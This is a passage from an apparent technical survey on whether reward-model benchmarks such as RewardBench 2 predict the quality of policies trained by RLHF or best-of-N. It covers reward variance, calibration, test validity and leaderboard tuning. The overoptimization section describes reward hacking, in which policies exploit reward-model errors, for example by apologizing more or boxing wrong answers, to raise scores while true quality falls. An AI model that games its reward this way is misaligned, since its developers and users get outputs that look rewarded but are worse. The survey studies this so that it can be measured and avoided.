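If optimizing with the standard raises the score from 1.0 to 3.0, and optimizing with the copy raises it to 2.2, the copy achieves 60% of the possible gain.

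The correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench prompts was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems too harsh for correlations of this size, but they are right that reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. Fisher's formula doesn't apply to the 90 pairings because they all come from the same ten reward models.

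The subject of the test items mattered for best-of-N. Results on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths items, but only 0.28 with accuracy on safety items. For PPO, accuracy on maths items hardly predicted the maths results (0.15). Replacing the benchmark's prompts with reworded ones steadily weakened the correlation for PPO but affected it less for best-of-N.

Increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to five raised the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Both gains are within the margin of error, so they give only a little support to RewardBench 2's format of four answers per prompt.

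Correlations in practice could easily be lower than in this setting. Here, the imperfect reward models differed from the standard because of random label errors, while real reward models also share systematic biases, such as a preference for confident answers. The reward models in this setting were also built from the policy model itself, so there was no mismatch between their base model and the policy.

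### What developers report

Reports from AI companies suggest something similar, although they contain less data. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), which describes Alibaba's Qwen models, states that reward model benchmarks did not accurately predict how well the resulting policies performed, but it gives no figures.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia report that they chose their reward models mainly by score on the first RewardBench. Low scorers usually produced poor policies, they report, but the top scorer didn't always produce the best one. They suggest that differences above 90 mean little because the benchmark is close to its limit. However, the top scorer did best in the one comparison they published in detail. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on RewardBench, and used each to train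 the same small policy. The policy trained with the largest reward model got the best results on a chat test called ArenaHard, after an adjustment for style, and scored about 3% higher on a maths competition than the one trained with the smallest. Because size and benchmark score rose together, the comparison can't show which of them a developer should use to choose a reward model.

Other studies suggest that a benchmark predicts best when its content resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* used 17 reward models to train a policy with GRPO on prompts in several languages. Scores on M-RewardBench, which uses translated prompts, explained less than 10% of the variance in the results. Scores on the study's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%, equivalent to a correlation of at least 0.77, with an interval from about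 0.47 to 0.91.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. It uses two judges that decide whether an answer meets each item on a checklist, and the weighted total serves as the reward. One judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out yes or no, and the other was a probe that read the internal activity of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

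| Measure | 8B model writing yes or no | 1.7B model with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general questions | 0.888 | 0.875 |
| Agreement on science questions (F1 score) | 0.609 | 0.835 |
| Science score of the trained policy (0.232 before training) | 0.594 | 0.643 |

The 8B judge scored slightly higher on the general questions, so a developer relying on them would have picked it. The smaller judge did better on the science questions, which matched the training task, and it trained the better policy with less than a tenth of the judging time. This is weak evidence because it compares only two judges, but it is consistent with the larger studies.

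### Good agreement and bad choices

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across a whole dataset. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that this check can mislead. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, a level many teams would accept.

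Landesberg then measured how much of the possible gain the judge achieved when it chose the answer:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Recovery was only 21%. The judge found the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts lead to poor answers from every model, and both the judge and the reference gave those answers low scores. This raises the correlation but does not help in choosing among four answers to one prompt. Once Landesberg removed each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two-thirds of its comparisons ended in ties.

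Ranking accuracy avoids the first of these problems because it only compares answers to the same prompt, but easy comparisons can still inflate it. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Some of the wrong answers in RewardBench 2 come from models instructed to make mistakes, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models spot these more easily than natural mistakes. In best-of-N, by contrast, all the answers come from one policy and are often similar.

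Having GPT-5 compare two answers directly instead of rating each one separately raised recovery on pairs from 21% to 61%. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, so developers should try both methods on their own task.

Landesberg's comparison of five judges, on 500 of the prompts, gives a more favourable picture of the overall correlation:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
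|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. It was therefore a good guide to which judge to use, at least among five that differ this much, although it predicted poorly how much a judge would achieve.

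### The criterion problem

Each of these studies treats some outcome as the true measure of a policy's quality, but all of these outcomes have faults. Psychologists call this the criterion problem. The tests in Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 study mostly have checkable answers, which makes them objective but leaves out much of what people want from a chatbot. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the responses they like, and style affects their choices. ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, and Wen and colleagues use a reward model as their standard.

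Random faults in a criterion make a benchmark look worse than it is. If the reliability of the benchmark scores is $\rho_x$ and that of the criterion is $\rho_y$, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

This effect was small for the votes in the PPE study. The ratings of the nine policies had a standard deviation of about 17 points and a standard error of about 5, so their reliability was roughly 0.92. Correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.80. The ratings could be less reliable than this, because each reward model was used to train only one policy, and a second training run might have turned out differently.

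Shared faults are more dangerous, because they make a benchmark look better than it is. Suppose that a benchmark's answer key, the reward models and the criterion all favour long answers. Reward models strongly biased toward length would then score well and train policies that write long answers, which would do well on the criterion. The correlation between benchmark and criterion would be high even if none of the answers had improved. Something like this happened with Nvidia's smallest reward model. The policy it trained wrote longer and longer answers, and did noticeably better on ArenaHard without the adjustment for style than with it.

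PPE is exposed to this problem because its human preference pairs, most of its training prompts and its final ratings all come from Chatbot Arena. This shared source is a strength for developers who want to please people like Arena's visitors, but for others the 0.77 may overstate how well PPE predicts results. When Frick and colleagues repeated their analysis with ratings adjusted for style, the correlations fell slightly for the human preference pairs and stayed the same for the checkable answers, so style explains only a little of the result.

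Sample size is the other obstacle. Estimating a correlation of 0.8 to within about 0.1 takes around 50 reward models, and the RLHF studies, including those by Ma and colleagues and Lai and colleagues, have used between about six and 17. The existing evidence justifies using RewardBench 2 to find a good reward model for best-of-N on tasks like those in the study. For RLHF, it justifies rejecting reward models with very low scores. A developer choosing between two high scorers would learn more from a short training run with each, judged by at least two criteria that don't share biases.

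## Why accurate ranking does not guarantee good training

Two reward models can rank every answer on a benchmark in the same order and still train policies of very different quality, because RLHF also uses the size of the scores and eventually leads a policy to write answers unlike any on the benchmark.

### The same order with different spacing

Suppose a user asks how to get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt, and a policy has four possible answers. A is excellent, B is good, C is poor and D is gibberish. Two reward models rank the answers correctly, so both have 100% ranking accuracy. One spreads its scores out, and the other gives the three readable answers similarly high scores.

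| Answer | Policy's chance of writing it | Spread-out scores | Bunched scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40% | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| C | 29% | −0.4 | 0.96 |
| D | 1% | −1.0 | −1.00 |

With the spread-out scores, the policy's average reward is 0.294. The reward variance is the average squared distance from that figure, weighted by how often the policy writes each answer:

$$0.30(0.706)^2 + 0.40(0.006)^2 + 0.29(-0.694)^2 + 0.01(-1.294)^2 \approx 0.306$$

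With the bunched scores, the average reward is 0.960 and the variance is about 0.039, nearly eight times smaller. Almost all of this variance comes from D, which the policy generates once in a hundred tries.

The variance matters because the RLHF algorithm PPO, like other policy gradient methods, compares each answer's reward with an average and makes the above-average answers more probable. If a batch contains only A, B and C, the bunched scores differ by at most 0.04, so PPO barely changes the policy.

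Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this slows learning however accurate the reward model is. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is an average over the training prompts. An eightfold drop in variance doubles this minimum, and a thousandfold drop multiplies it by ten. The result applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the reward model's own scores.

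A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly while giving them almost equal scores. The rewards then have little variance, which can make training arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues show that training can be faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it scores one excellent answer much higher than all the others.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. If a weaker policy writes A and B 5% of the time each, C 40% and D 50%, the bunched scores now have a variance of 0.97 and the spread-out scores only 0.26. The bunched reward model would be good for training a policy to stop writing gibberish, but poor for training one to go from good answers to excellent ones. A single leaderboard can't reflect this because it gives each reward model one rank for all policies.

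Best-of-N avoids the problem, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer available.

### Evidence on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of true quality. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy to be trained. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all six on a common scale, since multiplying every score by 3 would raise the variance ninefold. Finally, they used each reward model to train the policy, a small language model called Pythia-2.8B.

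After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The squeezed reward model was perfectly accurate but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes, training with an imperfect reward model worked better than training with ArmoRM. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

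With only six reward models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five ordinary models identically, so the contrast between the two measures depends on the squeezed model, an artificial case. The experiment confirms that low variance can slow training, but not that it often does.

A second experiment used four public reward models that scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the first RewardBench. The model that raised true quality the most differed from policy to policy. The lowest scorer had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but much of that rise didn't carry over to true quality because the model was inaccurate. A useful reward model needs both accuracy and variance. Low variance may partly explain why the top scorer in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments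 barely improved the policy.

Some training methods should be less affected when a reward model gives responses to the same prompt similar scores. GRPO, in its usual form, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would spread the scores out but also magnify any random noise in them.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy also penalizes all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some mistakes do no harm in training and others help.

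They start from the speed at which training changes an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability. In the simplest case, where a change to one answer doesn't affect the others, the speed is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the policy's current probability of writing the answer, $r(y)$ is the answer's reward, and $V$ is the policy's average reward. An answer becomes more likely only if its reward is above average, and the probabilities of common answers change faster than those of rare ones.

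In one simulation, a policy writes the best answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and each of three bad ones 15% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for each bad one, so the policy's average reward is 0. With an average of 0, each answer's logit grows at a speed equal to its probability times its reward, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the mediocre answer and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the best one. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer and stays there for a long time.

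Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer −1. The average reward falls to −0.9, the best answer's logit grows at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre answer's logit shrinks. The policy moves directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error has no upper limit as the best answer's starting probability gets smaller.

| Error by the reward model | Effect | Reason |
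|---|---|---|
| Wrong score, but still below the policy's average | Usually benign | The answer loses probability anyway |
| Wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes | Benign | The answer hardly affects training |
| Low score for a common, mediocre answer | Can be beneficial | The policy doesn't get stuck on it |
| Middling score for a common, bad answer | Harmful | The policy can get stuck on it |
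| Higher score for a bad answer than for the best one | Harmful | The policy can learn to give the bad answer |

The first row has an exception. If the wrongly scored answer is the best one available, training will push the policy away from it.

An experiment with a real language model supports the idea that policies can get stuck on mediocre answers. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two constraints in the same answer, one much easier than the other. When they gave half the reward for meeting one constraint, the policy could learn only the easier one. When they rewarded only answers that met both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Withholding credit for mediocre answers therefore risks teaching the policy nothing when good answers are rare.

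### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the first row of the table into a new measure. If $\bar V$ is an estimate of the policy's average reward on a prompt, based on ten sampled answers, the harm-aware accuracy over $n$ items with $K$ worse answers each is

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{j \le K} r(x_i,y_{ij}^{-}) < \max\big\{r(x_i,y_i^{+}),\, \bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big]$$

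The only change from ordinary ranking accuracy is the addition of $\bar V$, the policy's average score. A reward model is counted as correct if it scores every worse answer below either the better answer or $\bar V$.

One RewardBench 2 item is about a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. A reward model that gives the correct answer 0.2 and the three wrong ones 0.5, −0.3 and −0.6 would fail this item under ordinary ranking accuracy, because 0.5 is more than 0.2. If the policy's own answers to this prompt have an average reward of 0.9, the reward model earns the harm-aware point, because 0.5 is less than 0.9 and training would steer the policy away from all four answers. If their average reward is 0.1, it doesn't earn that point.

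The measure can overrate a reward model. A model that scores the policy's own answers above everything on the benchmark gets a perfect score, even if it ranks every benchmark item backwards.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, which ranged from the leader on RewardBench 2 to one that scored 30.6. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 156 training runs, and again used ArmoRM as the true standard. They calculated the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in true quality. They also calculated the regret, which is the share of the best possible gain that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

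Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation and lower regret than ordinary accuracy, but no correlation reached 0.4 and some were negative. These accuracies were measured on the prompts used in training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 items was a much worse predictor, with negative correlations and high regret.

With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the advantage of harm-aware accuracy is uncertain, although it also appeared with another set of prompts, another reward model as the standard, and a GPT model as the judge. The poor result for RewardBench 2 does not directly test the published scores, because the team left out the Ties domain and replaced the answer key with ArmoRM's preferences. The result still suggests that developers should measure accuracy on prompts like the ones they will train on.

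### Limits of the theory

Both sets of proofs simplify training considerably by assuming very small steps and exact knowledge of the best direction for each step. Real algorithms estimate that direction from a few sampled answers. Some of Razin and colleagues' results also assume that each answer has its own parameter. Shang and colleagues allow answers to share parameters but consider only one prompt.

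The conclusions can change when answers share parameters. If a mediocre answer resembles the best one, training the policy towards it may also make the best one more likely, so the policy doesn't necessarily get stuck. If the two answers require opposite parameter changes, the policy might never reach the best one.

The most striking results also prove only that certain reward models exist. They show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, but not how often developers produce such a model. The proof that errors on rare answers are harmless holds only for a limited training time. The longer the training, the rarer an answer must be for the proof to cover it, and training can eventually make a rare answer common.

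### Overoptimization

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets high rewards by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained with it could raise its reward by apologizing more. Overoptimization is the stage at which further training keeps raising the reward but lowers true quality. This is one possible explanation for the collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B.

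A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with an accurate reward model:

| Answer | Policy's chance of writing it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model misranks only pairs that include answer 3. On a benchmark of pairs of different answers sampled from this policy, it would rank about 92% of the pairs correctly. Best-of-4 sampling would raise the average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84. But a hundred samples include answer 3 about 87% of the time, so best-of-100 would lower the average to 0.47.

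*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, is the classic study of this pattern. They trained "proxy" reward models on the preferences of a "gold" reward model, which stood in for human annotators, and then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. For best-of-N, this distance and the gain in gold score are

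$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}, \qquad \text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{with } d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to about best-of-147. They also found that a KL penalty during reinforcement learning brought no measurable improvement in the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance.

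Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

They derived this from a simplified model in which the true qualities of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. It also explained 97% to 99% of the variance in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Since the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the data, ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to it, which would raise the gain by about 12% if the budget was 9. A developer can't determine the budget from a benchmark score, so two reward models with the same score could fail at very different points in training. Wen and colleagues observed this in their artificial setting,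 where reward models of similar accuracy differed considerably in how they overoptimized.

### Testing reward models for overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to measure the problem directly. For each of 14 reward models, they sampled 1,024 answers to each of 500 maths problems and plotted two curves as the policy moved away from its starting point. One curve, $f$, shows the true reward, and the other, $g$, shows the reward model's score. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

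$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

A reward model that follows the true reward perfectly has a $\gamma$ of 0. This measure predicted results in both best-of-64 and PPO. The PPO result ($r^2$ above 0.7) is better evidence, because the correlation with best-of-64 is partly expected: $\gamma$ and the best-of-64 test both use best-of-N on some of the same problems.

Calculating $\gamma$ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, which is too many for routine use. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 cheaper benchmark designs to see which gave results closest to it. These are some of the results for one policy, with correct final answers as the true standard:

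| Better answer | Worse answers | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human solution | One from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| Solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one wrong answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| Solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |

The first row describes the maths items in the original RewardBench. Their human solutions averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for machine-written ones, so a reward model could tell them apart by length without checking the maths. The last row resembles the format of RewardBench 2, which favours the newer benchmark, at least for maths.

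Kim and colleagues warn against designing benchmarks only to match $\gamma$. One design had an $r^2$ of nearly 0.9 with $\gamma$ but 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached 0.83 with PPO results. With 14 reward models, the difference between 0.74 and 0.83 could easily be chance. The warning is still sensible, because $\gamma$ depends on the policy and on how far the optimization goes.

Best-of-N may be less prone to overoptimization than the theory suggests. However, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the reward model's scores. A benchmark average could easily miss errors in that top 1%. In one of their simulations, true quality declined as N grew even though the reward model's rank accuracy was 0.83.

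In real data, however, Gui and colleagues rarely found such declines. Across 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 answers per prompt, all the declines were in code generation. In another test, with up to 256 answers per maths problem, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when given the question. Gui and colleagues also built a statistic that uses only the highest-scoring answers. It was about as good as rank accuracy at predicting where a limit on N would help.

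These results are reassuring mainly for best-of-N. Even best-of-1,024 has a KL divergence of only 5.9 from the original policy, while RLHF has no such built-in limit.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the preference probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for its scores match how often people prefer each answer. For example, among pairs where the formula gives the favoured answer a probability of 80%, people should prefer that answer about 80% of the time. Ranking accuracy can't detect poor calibration. If a developer doubles all of a reward model's scores, a gap of 1.5 becomes 3 and the probability rises from 82% to 95%, but the ranking stays the same.

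The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) also uses for reward models. It sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability and averages the gap between stated and actual frequencies:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{actual frequency}_b - \text{average prediction}_b\big|$$

Suppose a reward model assigns a probability of 90% to the answer it favours in 60 pairs and is right in 75% of them. In another 40 pairs, it assigns 60% and is right in 60%. Its calibration error, the average gap between probability and accuracy weighted by the number of pairs, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

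*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on all of RewardBench 2 except the Ties subset. They converted each reward model's scores for the four answers into probabilities and compared these with the answer key. Better-calibrated models tended to score higher on the benchmark, but the two rankings didn't match perfectly. The link between calibration and benchmark score was strongest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and precise instructions.

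When the answer key has one correct answer per item, such a test can show whether a reward model is overconfident about matching the key, but not whether 60% of people would prefer an answer to which the model gives a 60% probability. Checking that would require several annotators per item.

Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on training to future work. Calibration might sometimes hurt training. If people split 52 to 48 between two answers, a calibrated reward model should score them only 0.08 apart. When most of a policy's answers are that close, accurate probabilities produce low reward variance, which could slow training for the reason Razin and colleagues identified.

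## What happens when reward models are chosen by score

In the PPO study by Malik and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score produced a policy that scored 54.5. Picking one of the study's 17 reward models at random would have produced a policy that scored at least 55.6 on average, even though the team had deliberately made three of them bad.

The decision inference assumes that choosing by score gives better results than choosing in some other way, so testing it requires an alternative to compare with. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, suggests weighing the benefits and risks of a proposed use against those of rival proposals. One rival here is DPO, which brought the same policy to 60.3, compared with 60.7 for the best of the 17 reward models. Choosing by score gave a result 5.8 points below DPO's, and a perfect choice would have beaten DPO by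 0.4 points.

For best-of-16 with the same policy, the top-scoring reward model was the best choice. These figures come from one policy and one team's reward models, so they may not apply elsewhere, but they show that choosing the top scorer can work well for one use and badly for another.

### Do bad effects make a test invalid?

Testing researchers disagree about whether a failure like the one with PPO counts against the validity of the test or only against the decision based on it. The title of James Popham's 1997 article, "Consequential Validity: Right Concern – Wrong Concept", sums up the second view, that consequences matter but are not part of validity. The National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB) illustrates this view with an imaginary test that detects a type of cancer very accurately, but many people who test positive then kill themselves. The test's developers should look out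 for this terrible consequence, but it doesn't change how well the test detects cancer.

Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, start from the causal definition of validity in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden. They separate three questions: whether a test meets that definition, whether anyone has good evidence that it does, and whether people should use the test, which depends on moral and political aims. A good answer to one can't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, if using an IQ test has helped society, that doesn't make the test a better measure of intelligence. Cizek adds that nobody has ever produced the single overall judgment of meaning and use that Messick's definition calls for.

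On this view, the quality of the chatbots that developers build using RewardBench 2 doesn't affect whether its answer keys are correct, such as those about which triangles are acute. The wrong keys would still be wrong even if the benchmark had led developers to build better chatbots.

Messick's best argument is that a test contains value judgments before anyone uses it. The equal weights in RewardBench 2 and the name "Safety" for one set of rules about refusals are both value judgments, and they influence what developers try to build. If an appraisal ignores those effects, the benchmark still isn't neutral, and the judgments are harder to notice.

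A second argument concerns tests that people use to bring about change. *Consequential Validity and the Transformation of Tests*, an article about using students' scores to rate their teachers, argues that the validity of such a test depends on whether it achieves the purpose of the policy behind it. RewardBench 2 is partly a test of this kind. Malik and colleagues offer it as a target for "hillclimbing" (making repeated changes to raise a score), and they name room for hillclimbing as one benefit of lowering the score for random guessing to 25%. If a benchmark's builders want it to steer development, it is fair to ask them what effects it has on the resulting models.

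The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Messick counts a bad effect against validity only if it results from something the test left out or measured by mistake, so he could accept that the cancer test is accurate. Kane argues that bad consequences can make a use unacceptable without invalidating the underlying interpretation. In the chain of six inferences, the decision inference can fail while the other five hold. Cizek wants people to justify each use separately, with methods from programme evaluation such as cost-benefit analysis and consulting everyone affected.

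The remaining dispute is mostly about who has to collect the evidence. According to the critics, a leaderboard's builders only have to show what the scores mean, while Messick holds that they should also find out what happens when people follow the ranking. Shepard argues that a test's purpose shapes its design, so validation should examine that purpose too. This seems right for leaderboards, because a ranking is of little use except for making choices. But the critics are right to want two separate verdicts, because a single one could make a leaderboard that many developers find useful seem more accurate than it is.

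### Flawed tests and misused scores

Messick's rule also helps with working out what to fix after something goes wrong.

Suppose a developer picks the reward model that scores best on the maths items in the first RewardBench, and that model scored well by preferring boxed answers, because only the correct answers were boxed. A policy trained with it could learn to put wrong answers in boxes. This harm comes from a flaw in the test, and the remedy is to change the items. Messick calls the flaw construct-irrelevant easiness, where an accidental clue lets some test takers succeed without the skill being tested.

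The top scorer in the PPO study was misused. Its best-of-16 results confirm that it judged answers well. The problem came from pairing it with a policy that had gone through different training, and better benchmark items wouldn't have prevented that.

Some failures could be blamed on either the benchmark or the people using it. Suppose a company uses the top-scoring model on RewardBench 2 to train a chatbot for Hindi speakers, and the chatbot turns out to be rude in Hindi. The company misused the score if it only means that the model can pick the better answer in English, but if it means good judgment in general, the benchmark is at fault for having no Hindi items. The benchmark's builders could escape blame by narrowing their claim after complaints arrive, which is a good reason to make them state it beforehand. Even under the narrow claim, the company would still have to explain its choice,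 because the usual rule in testing is that anyone who uses a score for a new purpose must justify that use.

Bad effects can also reveal flaws that nobody suspected. Cizek describes an experiment in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line as fast as they could. The line was so close that people with longer arms had no room to move quickly, so men failed at a higher rate than women. The failure rates showed that the test of packing speed was partly a test of arm length. Similarly, if policies trained with several top-ranked reward models all picked up the same odd habit, the benchmark's builders should look for items that reward it.

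### Tuning to a public test

Freiesleben and Zezulka trace AI leaderboards to the American defence research agency DARPA, which wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. In the late 1980s, it began giving researchers public data to build their systems with and scoring the systems on data the researchers hadn't seen. RewardBench 2, by contrast, has public prompts and answer keys, so developers can test a reward model on them as often as they like before releasing it.

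Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score can inflate that score even if no test item gets into the training data. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a reward model and releases the one that scores highest on RewardBench 2. The standard error of the average score is about 1.07 points. If the ten scores were independent, the highest would be on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so luck would add about 1.6 points to the released version's score. The real gain would be smaller because all ten versions answer the same items and tend to get lucky on the same ones. It could still matter, since the leader is only 2.0 points ahead of the runner-up.

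Metric capture is a broader problem, in which a score stops tracking quality because people have optimized for it. Scores on the first RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree less closely for other developers' reward models than for those of Malik and colleagues, who suspect that metric capture of the first benchmark is the reason. They had tuned their own models for performance in actual use or trained them for open-ended exploration, so these models serve as a rough control group.

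Malik and colleagues' models aren't an ideal control group. They share a training method and come mostly from two datasets, so their scores on the two versions would be correlated anyway, and the deliberately bad models among them raise the correlation further. Metric capture is a plausible explanation for the gap, and the leader's unusual agreement with suspect answer keys is consistent with it, but neither finding proves it. A better test would compare reward models from before and after the benchmark's release on a hidden set of new items. If only the later models did worse on the hidden items than on the public ones, tuning would be the likely cause.

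The same study has clearer evidence of the harm that choosing by average score can do. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets. The Tulu mix has 270,000 preferences labelled by GPT-4o. The Skywork mix has 80,000 preferences that its developers selected from existing datasets. Malik and colleagues say the mix was meant to produce reward models that score very highly on existing benchmarks. The table gives the best result for each combination of base model and data.

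| Base model | Average with Tulu data | Average with Skywork data | Factuality with Tulu data | Factuality with Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 60.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 62.5 |

A developer choosing by average would pick the Skywork data every time, for a gain of about 2.4 points. The price would be about 11 points on Factuality, the domain that best predicted best-of-16 results. (Training on both datasets gave a higher average than either alone and avoided most of the loss.)

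Salaudeen and colleagues compare training towards a poor measure to "teaching to the test". They also point out that leaderboards have benefits. Training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too. Developers should therefore trust a reward model more if it improves on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and PPE than if it improves on only one benchmark.

### Copying the recipe instead of the model

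A developer who downloads a reward model from a leaderboard gets a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. Malik and colleagues advise taking the recipe instead, meaning the training data and settings.

Their results show that choosing a reward model by its leaderboard score can lead to a worse policy. With both datasets combined, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, and one built on Tulu 8B SFT scored 68.2. But the policy in the PPO study was Tulu 8B SFT, and it reached at most 56.4 with the Llama-based reward models, compared with at least 59.5 with the ordinary matched ones. In this case, choosing the higher-scoring checkpoint would probably have lowered the policy's score by at least 3 points.

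Copying a recipe takes more work than downloading a file, and sometimes it isn't possible. Skywork AI, for example, hasn't released the current leader's training data. A leaderboard could mark the entries whose data and code are public. It could also show how each recipe performs on several base models, so developers could better predict the results of following it.

Nvidia's work on Nemotron-Cascade shows that at least one large company has chosen reward models mainly by score. Leaderboards influence research too. Frick and colleagues took the nine reward models for their training study from the top of RewardBench, so the study didn't test lower-ranked models. Two cases can't show how common the practice is. Records of which reward models open-source developers download, and what they train with them, would be much better evidence.

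### Users whom the items leave out

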